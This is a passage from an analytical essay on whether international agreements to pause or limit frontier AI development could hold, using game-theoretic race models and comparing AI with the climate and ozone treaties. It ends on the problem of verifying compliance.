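| 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 500 |

The agreements with the most members thus tend to achieve little. In this example, a treaty with two members does ten times as much good as one that everybody joins, though it also leaves far more undone. Barrett concluded that when many countries share the resource, such agreements can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating.

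This conclusion assumes that the countries are identical, that there is only one treaty, and that members can neither pay outsiders to join nor punish them for staying out. If the four members could impose a penalty of more than 7 on each outsider, a fifth country would join. Trade restrictions on outsiders, for example, helped the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals attract nearly every country. Real environmental treaties also tend to have more than four members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports an average of 25, with more than three-quarters having over five. Either those treaties require little of their members or the assumptions are too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the number of members.

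Barrett also studied countries that interact repeatedly and can punish a violation later. He required that the punishing countries not prefer to cancel the punishment and start afresh. This condition is hard for an AI pause to meet. If China secretly trained a forbidden model and the United States responded by resuming its own training, Americans would face the extra danger too. The American government would then be tempted to accept an apology, and China might count on that.

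For AI, the most important factor is how many countries need to take part. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests that climate talks would achieve more with only the twenty or so largest emitters, even if those split into two or three competing treaties. For frontier models, the equivalent group is mainly the United States and China. Suppose only two countries are involved, and each one that complies loses 10 points but gives both countries 6. Without a treaty neither complies, because each would lose 10 points to gain 6. With a treaty both comply and end up 2 points ahead, and neither wants to leave because the other would then stop complying too. Free riding is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a pause between two governments than to a climate treaty among nearly two hundred. But a country that cheats secretly gains 6 points instead of 2 until the other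 notices.

### When one failure ruins everything

Countries have less reason to free ride in a weakest-link problem. Suppose each of the ten countries receives 30 if all of them comply and nothing otherwise, and complying still costs each one 10. If all comply, each gains a net 20. A country that quits saves 10 but loses 30, so none has a reason to free ride.

Joining is still risky because the others may not comply. If *p* is the chance that all nine comply, a country can expect to gain 30*p* − 10 by joining, so joining is worthwhile if *p* is at least one-third. If the country is equally confident in each of the others and their decisions are independent, its confidence in each must be at least the ninth root of one-third, or about 88.5 per cent. The confidence needed rises with the number of other countries, from about 33 per cent with one to almost 99 per cent with 99.

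The drafters could reduce this risk by having the treaty take effect only after all ten countries ratify it, so that no country is bound by a treaty that others have refused to join. This wouldn't stop a country from ratifying the treaty and then cheating, so members would still need a way to check on one another.

A ban on releasing dangerous AI models is also harder to maintain than this example suggests. A country that broke the ban could win customers and influence, and if those were worth 25 to it, it would do better by cheating than by complying and getting 20. The problem would then be a prisoner's dilemma again, and trusting the others to comply would not solve it.

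### What a race does to safety

Economists and philosophers have also modelled how far competitors in an AI race would cut safety if nobody stopped them. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

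A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards rivals, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, where teams know nobody's skill, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill can vary twice as widely as safety.

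| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The table is useful for its pattern, not as a forecast, because teams in the model can choose any level of risk up to certain disaster and the figures depend on how much skill matters. Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowledge of the teams' skill also makes it more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone's skill is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of one. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one ahead by 1 takes no risk.

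Teams that are fully hostile to each other fear a disaster no more than losing, which makes them reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing, even to a hostile rival. The paper presents the KU Leuven model in which a leader may pause while the laggard races, and it had not been peer reviewed when it was released in May. In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

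The formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states that value coming second at nothing and are fairly sure what it takes to win. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to win lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, because racing is less tempting when it is less likely to decide the winner.

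### When a larger lead or better information raises the risk

A larger lead made the leader more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can make the laggard more reckless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the two states are level, both can safely pause as long as each trusts the other. If one is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, it pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races because it has little to lose. The laggard then wins about 38 per cent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is nearly 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race and zero when both pause. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

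*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. People playing a laboratory game are only a rough guide to how governments behave, but a government that is falling behind may have even stronger reasons to take risks.

How hostile the rivals are also seems to matter. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with races between highly adversarial rivals, where one can't count on such restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a pact in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology.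 If the rewards of being ahead are high, this pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two is in a middle range.

Learning a rival's capabilities has mixed effects for a similar reason. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that two states may discover they are far apart and compete less, or discover they are nearly level and drastically cut safety to win. It is hard to say which would happen between the United States and China, because nobody knows whether a lag of four to eight months counts as large or small in these models.

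Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a better case for openness. Writing in September, after Amodei called for developers to pace frontier development, they asked when two companies would do so without being forced. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the best AI system gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. If it is high enough, permanent racing by both is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down temporarily even if its rival never does.

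Secrecy makes restraint harder in this middle range. If a company can develop a model in secret for months, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. Restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the companies they model care only about profit, and a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down.

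This is broadly compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a rival for speeding up, but only after they see it happen. A treaty should therefore prioritize information about whether each side is keeping the rules over detailed information about how close each side is to a breakthrough, which is riskier to share.

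The rule also affects how much a cheater could gain before others react. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a state's chance of winning. A state that leaves a pause with a huge stock of idle chips could resume training the next day, while one that had never installed the chips would need much longer, giving others time to respond.

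### When nobody knows where the danger begins

So far the governments have had at least a rough idea of the risk. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have used experiments about climate change to study what happens when people don't know how far they can go before a catastrophe. In theory, if everyone knows the danger point and avoiding it is worth enough, no country wants to be the one whose emissions push the world past it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

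In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten people play a game for real money. Players could give tokens to a common pool, and if the pool fell short of a threshold, each of them lost 15 euros. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always reached it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference when the threshold was known.

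If the threshold is known, a player who keeps the last token the group needs loses 15 euros. If it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, keeping one token raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average and the whole group 1.50 euros. If the token is worth a euro to the player, the player gains by keeping it, although the group as a whole loses. Every other player has the same reason to keep one, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

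In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level and fails above it. The players' behaviour changed sharply around that level, as predicted. In other experiments, players still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none, and groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

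AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training for MIRI's draft treaty because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. A government that wants to allow one more training run can always argue that this one probably won't cause a disaster, and it will usually be right. Better safety research might do little for cooperation until it narrowed the uncertainty enough, and then help a great deal.

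A treaty can set an exact limit, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but that only makes violations easier to identify. Going slightly over the limit wouldn't trigger a catastrophe, so governments would have to enforce it themselves, whereas in Barrett's theory the threat of catastrophe deters violations. But two governments that can inspect each other's data centres have better ways to build trust than ten players who can only make pledges, and they have a lot more to lose than 15 euros.

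### Which game governments think they are in

A government's preferences are difficult to infer from the fact that it is racing, because players race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in a stag hunt if they don't trust each other. Calls for cooperation are weak evidence too. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would like its rival to slow down, so it has a reason to praise restraint. This applies especially to China, which would catch up if the United States paused and China didn't.

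American statements about AI mostly emphasise winning. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this thinking, traces it partly to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski's theory that a clearly superior power prevents wars because weaker states would be foolish to challenge it. On that view, stopping for safety tests makes a country less secure.

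Trump's position may be even less favourable to a treaty than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If both prefer the race, the game is called deadlock, and a treaty can't help because neither wants one. In the 2026 experiment, which outcome players should prefer depends on the risk of losing everything. Before allowing for that risk, a player can expect to earn 59 if both always develop safely and 68 if both always develop unsafely. Both are therefore better off racing unless the risk is above about 13 per cent. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", so he presumably thinks the risk is well below that.

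Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They point to Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a government can pay for a testing institute and still be unwilling to give up the lead in AI. Roussel and colleagues also mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after thousands of people called for a ban on building it.

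Governments may also see more to gain from breaking some AI rules than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. It treats the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does. The American and Chinese governments seem to make a similar distinction. Trump rejects anything that would "stifle" AI but, according to Bessent, agreed with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country would benefit from a machine starting a war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep that promise if the other does.

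One way to test which game a government is in would be to offer it a limit that applied only while inspectors confirmed that its rival was obeying the same limit. A government in a stag hunt should accept, one in a prisoner's dilemma might sign and then try to evade the inspectors, and one in deadlock would refuse. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that he would refuse a pause on these terms, and China's answer is harder to guess.

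A serious accident could change these preferences, but it would have to change them on both sides. In the RAND example, suppose that after an accident the United States put its loss from the shared risk at 40, while China still put its own at 10. China would accelerate whatever the United States did. The United States would then get 20 by accelerating and nothing by holding back, so it would accelerate too, even though it believed the race was a mistake.

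## What climate diplomacy achieved, and how far AI resembles it

In the RAND example, the race continued because two governments disagreed about how bad the same danger would be. Climate negotiators have struggled with this problem for more than thirty years. A low-lying island state and an oil exporter may both accept that the planet is warming, but the island fears losing its territory and the exporter fears losing its income, and both have to approve the same text.

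### From Rio to Copenhagen

Members of the UNFCCC aim to keep greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but the 1992 convention sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. Rich countries agreed to take the lead because they had emitted most of the gases and could best afford to cut them.

The members have never agreed on how to vote. Oil exporters objected to a draft rule allowing majority votes, so since 1995 the yearly conference has applied the other draft rules and decided by consensus. In practice, the chair adopts a text if nobody objects, or if the chair thinks the objections are too few to matter. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair overrode Bolivia, the only country still objecting, but it is hard to imagine her overriding China. The members tried again in November 2026 to settle how they make decisions, but failed and put the question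 on next year's agenda, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had none. According to the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30 per cent added, and it could not trade emission credits until it had done so. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would therefore owe 130 million tonnes of extra cuts. But it could ask for an easier target in the next period, or leave the protocol.

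The United States never ratified the protocol. Months before the Kyoto meeting, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed anyway but did not ask the Senate to consent, and George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada did ratify, with a target of 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but let its emissions rise far above that. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw, saying this would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars in emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the end of the commitment period, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if members could leave before its penalties applied.

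All 36 countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets through 2012 met them, nine by buying credits from abroad. This is only limited evidence that the treaty worked, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with communist-era industry before countries met in Kyoto. Global emissions kept growing. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment creating that period took effect only on 31 December 2020, its final day.

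By then governments had tried to replace Kyoto with something broader. At Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which together produced a large share of the world's emissions, wrote a short accord among themselves in the closing hours. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others objected to a text they had not helped to write, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord, not adopt it. But the accord's method, in which every country writes down its own pledge, became the basis of the next treaty.

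### Paris and the American exits

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, members try to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each government sets its own target and must submit a more ambitious one every five years. It must also report its progress, but it has no binding duty to meet its target. The OECD notes that only peer pressure pushes governments to raise their targets.

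This design attracted nearly every country, including China and India, which had refused binding limits under Kyoto. It has been much less successful at getting countries to submit their targets on time. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. A year later, about two-thirds of countries had done so.

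Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which made it easy for later presidents to leave and return. The United States left in November 2020 under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden, and left again in January 2026 under Trump. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UNFCCC. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States was still a member in December 2026 and could not leave before January 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

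At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, countries called for a tripling by 2035 of the money that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change. More than 80 governments also wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final text did not mention fossil fuels.

The same dispute prevented a main agreement at COP31 a year later in Antalya, Turkey. The latest draft left out the promise to move away from fossil fuels that countries had made in Dubai in 2023, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Countries also failed to agree on a baseline for the tripling they had promised in Belém, so the exact target is undefined. The Czech news report *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen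 přinesla*, from Centrum.cz, says these were the first UN climate talks since Copenhagen to end without a deal.

In Antalya, both the least willing countries and those that wanted a stronger text used the veto that consensus gave them, though people usually criticise consensus for giving a veto to the least willing. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out while many developing countries were willing to accept the text. A European Commission spokeswoman told reporters that the interests of a few countries had prevailed over the ambitions of most. An AI conference run by consensus could fail in the same way if, for example, Britain refused to sign a statement that left out loss of control over AI and the United States refused to sign one that included it.

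COP31 delegates still adopted 46 decisions, on issues including adaptation, finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. About 80 countries also backed a voluntary Turkish initiative, which did not need other countries' consent, to raise electricity's share of world energy use to 35 per cent by 2035.

### How much warming the talks prevented

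Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. Its estimates are considerably lower now than when countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

| Assumption | When countries adopted Paris | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries carry out their pledges | 3 to 3.5°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C | 2.6°C |

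IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* gives the earlier figures and reports UNEP's warning that changes in method make them hard to compare directly with the later ones. The 2026 figures are from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, a UNEP author said the outlook under countries' pledges worsened between 2025 and 2026 because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had revised past emissions upwards.

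Expected warming under current policies has thus fallen substantially, by about one degree in a decade, but emissions have not fallen. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP now says the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

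It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from diplomacy. One approach is to look at carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of economic output. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, a summary by researchers of their own study, reports that carbon intensity fell by about 3 per cent a year between 2015 and 2024, compared with about 1 per cent a year from 1960 to 2015. If it had kept falling at the old rate while economies grew as they did, carbon emissions in 2024 would have been about 20 per cent higher. Countries came fairly close to the fall of about 4 per cent a year that their pledges implied. The researchers say their data are consistent with an effect of the Paris Agreement but do not prove one.

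*We'll always have Paris*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, looked at 2006 to 2023 and found that the Paris Agreement had no global effect. The choice of starting year may explain much of the disagreement. If economies were already getting cleaner at a faster rate just before 2015, comparing the years after Paris with those years would show little change, while comparing them with the whole period since 1960 would show a big one.

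*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, tried to isolate the effects of Kyoto and Paris by comparing the emissions of countries that made commitments with a weighted average of countries that did not. It found no statistically distinguishable effect from either treaty. This is evidence against the view that governments cut emissions because a treaty requires it. But the method would miss an important kind of success, where a treaty also reduces emissions in countries without commitments. For example, if Germany subsidises solar panels partly because of a climate treaty and the panels become cheap everywhere, those countries buy them too, and both groups' emissions fall.

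Cheap solar panels account for a large part of the progress on emissions since the Paris Agreement in 2015. UNEP says that solar and wind power have grown faster since then than even the most optimistic forecasts. German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to lower the cost of solar, and both began well before 2015. China had its own reasons to build the factories, such as exports and cleaner air in its cities. But investors may also have put more money into clean energy because nearly every government had promised to cut emissions, and no one can observe what they would have invested without those promises.

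The OECD surveyed 70 government officials and 178 other experts about how climate policy would look if there had been no Paris Agreement. Average agreement that policies were stringent in 2024 was nearly 70 per cent in one group and 52 per cent in the other, but only 32 to 41 per cent when respondents imagined a world without the Paris Agreement. They were less sure that Paris had affected emissions. Climate officials have a reason to think that climate agreements matter, so these figures probably overstate the effect of Paris.

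Diplomacy probably deserves some of the credit for the one-degree fall in projected warming, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The latest pledges added little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that projected warming under countries' pledges had fallen by about 0.3°C in a year, but a change in method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

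### The ozone treaty

Governments did far better at protecting the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a full phase-out. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals the original treaty controlled. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

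The problem was easier in some ways. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. The negotiators took advantage of this concentration by having the treaty take effect once at least eleven countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The treaty therefore needed the support of large consumers, but not of most countries.

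Companies could also replace CFCs. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once the rules were coming, DuPont had good reason to want them to apply to its competitors too. The American government's analysis found that cutting CFCs would save the country far more in avoided skin cancers than it cost, even if no other country took part. This is a large part of why the United States, the leading producer, led the effort.

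But the treaty's design mattered too. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later to stop selling to them, so an outsider could not take over the trade. This resembles the penalty in Nordhaus's climate club, except that it restricted the dangerous product instead of taxing all imports from non-members. China and India still stayed out, because they wanted refrigerators and did not see why they should pay more for them. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, which already had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

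The treaty also lets its members tighten the rules quickly. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to make cuts in the chemicals already covered steeper or earlier, as long as that majority includes most rich members and most poor ones. The change then binds everyone without new ratifications. Scientists found in the late 1980s that the damage was worse than they had thought, and the members raised their targets within three years of signing. An AI treaty should copy this clause, because limits on training go out of date quickly.

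In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. *Collective Reciprocity* applied the same method to this change, the Kigali Amendment, and found a sharp fall in HFC emissions among the countries that took part. The paper attributes the difference to how members can punish each other. If Norway responded to the American exit from Paris by burning more oil, Bangladesh would suffer as much as the United States, so nobody wants to carry out that kind of punishment. Members of the ozone treaty can refuse to trade refrigerants with a country that stays out, which mainly hurts that country.

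That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because companies also had substitutes for HFCs. Replacing the gas in an air conditioner also costs much less than replacing a country's power stations. Trade limits might do less for a climate treaty, as they did in Nordhaus's simulation once the carbon price was high.

### AI and climate compared

| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | Compared with climate, AI looks |
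|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who matter | G20 countries emit about three-quarters of greenhouse gases | Mainly the United States and China, plus the countries that make chips | Easier |
| Measurability | Governments can estimate most emissions from fuel use | Inspectors can count chips, but a model's skills are harder to measure | Harder |
| Costs and benefits | Nearly everyone pays now, and the benefits come later and go to all countries | A few companies and their governments pay, and the benefits may come soon | Easier for testing, harder for a pause |
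| Speed | Five years of current emissions add about 0.1°C | Developers release new frontier models several times a year | Harder |
| Scientific agreement | Nearly complete on the cause | Experts disagree about how large and how near the danger is | Harder |
| Military value | Little from the emissions themselves | Possibly decisive | Harder |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and removing it is expensive | A company can switch off a closed model but can't recall published weights | Mixed |

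AI looks harder than climate on more rows than it looks easier, but the rows do not deserve equal weight. The most encouraging difference is the small number of countries involved. The stable-coalition models suggest that two governments can sustain a deal that two hundred can't, and Copenhagen showed that the main emitters could at least write one together. But with fewer countries, each one matters more. UNEP expected the American exit from Paris to cancel about a tenth of a degree of progress, but the other members' cuts still help. A pause in frontier training would not last long if the United States left.

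Climate policy is expensive for a large part of the population. Farmers, drivers and people with gas boilers all burn fuel, and when the French government raised fuel taxes in 2018, protests forced it to back down. Hardly anyone would notice if a new chatbot were delayed by thirty days, but AI rules may not always affect so few people. The world economy already ran on fossil fuels when climate talks began, whereas it is only starting to depend on AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that AI is still a small part of the global economy but cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that it will eventually affect almost 40 per cent of jobs. Once hospitals and banks run on the latest models, far more people will oppose a rule that delays the next one.

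Emissions are easier to measure than AI capabilities, but the measurements are less precise than people tend to think. UNEP's total for 2025 has an uncertainty of plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes, about 9 per cent, and its experts can't tell whether emissions rose or fell that year. To the extent that climate agreements still work, they do so because officials can check how much coal, oil and gas a country burns. Officials could check chips in a similar way for AI. But the same number of computing operations can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount.

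The worst difference from climate change is how fast AI changes. The Paris Agreement came twenty-three years after the UNFCCC, and even the ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. Delaying emissions cuts by five years adds about a tenth of a degree of warming, which harms many people but leaves governments facing roughly the same problem. ChatGPT, which introduced most people to modern AI, came out only four years ago. But AI might produce a single event that forces governments to act, which climate change has rarely done. Chatham House thinks that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous if its damage might be irreversible.

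The military row is the only one where climate offers no guidance. Closing coal plants doesn't make a country easier to invade, and few governments have had a security reason to refuse climate inspections. According to Chatham House, however, the American and Chinese governments think advanced AI could give them an advantage that no rival could match, and China can't accept inspections that would open its models' weights to outsiders.

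### Whether AI has its IPCC

Climate negotiators had a shared account of the science before they had a treaty. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UNFCCC two years later. In 2023, Hassabis wanted a similar body for AI. Chatham House argues that international agreements can't proceed without some shared assessment of the risks.

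The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the assessments, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, though the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. Saudi Arabia can try to soften a sentence about oil, but once it has approved the sentence, it is awkward for the country to dispute it later at a COP. The process is also very slow, with the last full cycle taking about eight years. Governments have not agreed on a date for the next report, which has raised doubts about whether it will be ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, according to the Lebanese news report *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية* (Lebanon24).

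Two bodies do part of this job for AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads more than a hundred experts, who review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what the text says. The report comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between. That suits AI much better than a report every eight years, but no government has approved the text, so any government can ignore it.

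The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. Each year they must summarize the policy-relevant evidence without recommending policies, a limit the IPCC also observes. Governments have more of a stake in this panel than in Bengio's report because they chose its members, although they don't approve the wording of its summaries either. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, the part that worries rival governments most.

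AI has something like the IPCC's scientists, but governments do not approve what they write line by line. I don't think this is a serious loss for most of the text, since a sentence about this spring's models could be obsolete by the time 190 governments had approved it.

 Approval might still be worth the trouble for a page or two, for instance on which test results should count as dangerous.

A bigger gap is access to evidence. Any country can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but the companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. Chatham House notes that these companies largely control technical evaluations of their own models and have commercial reasons to withhold the findings. Neither AI body can compel a developer to hand over its test results, so both may describe last year's public models well but know little about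 the models that matter most.

A shared account of the science may also matter less than people think. The IPCC published five assessments between 1990 and 2015, but global emissions still grew by 1.7 per cent a year over that period, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Because acting was cheap, governments signed the Montreal Protocol when the danger was plausible but scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

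### What "just look at climate" supports

Hassabis also told Axios in 2025 that there "seems to be less cooperation" on climate. The American exit and the collapse in Antalya over the following two years proved him right. The climate record also supports his more general worry. When nearly two hundred governments need a consensus, they take decades to reach it, a single election can remove one of the most important members, and governments fall well short of their promises when there is no penalty for breaking them.

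Expected warming is about a degree lower than it was before the Paris Agreement, and a decade of promises by nearly every government probably contributed to that. But the climate record doesn't show that AI rules need the same two hundred governments to agree. Climate talks include every country partly because every country emits, whereas only a few can train frontier models. Those few could negotiate without giving countries such as Tuvalu and Venezuela a veto.

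For some AI rules, ozone is a closer comparison than climate. As with ozone-depleting chemicals, a few companies make the product, members of a treaty could refuse to trade in it with outsiders, and the treaty could start with the main producers and tighten later. Testing before release fits this pattern fairly well because it costs little. A ban on models that can design viruses might also fit, if companies could remove that ability and still sell a model that helps chemists and doctors.

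For a long pause, treaties on nuclear weapons are a better guide than those on climate or ozone. Its members would have no substitute for the models they gave up, and at least two of them would worry about their armies as well as their companies. A safer product could make AI more like ozone. If a laboratory learned to build models that were just as capable but reliably under control, it would want its competitors to meet the same standard, as DuPont did, and its government would have a commercial reason to ask other countries to adopt it.

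## Whether compliance can be checked

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would have had to admit foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI treaty could likewise end up covering only what governments can check from a distance.

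*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, explains that a government often won't restrain itself unless its rivals do the same. An agreement is therefore unlikely to change much if nobody can detect a breach. Governments may still sign it, since they could break it without being caught.

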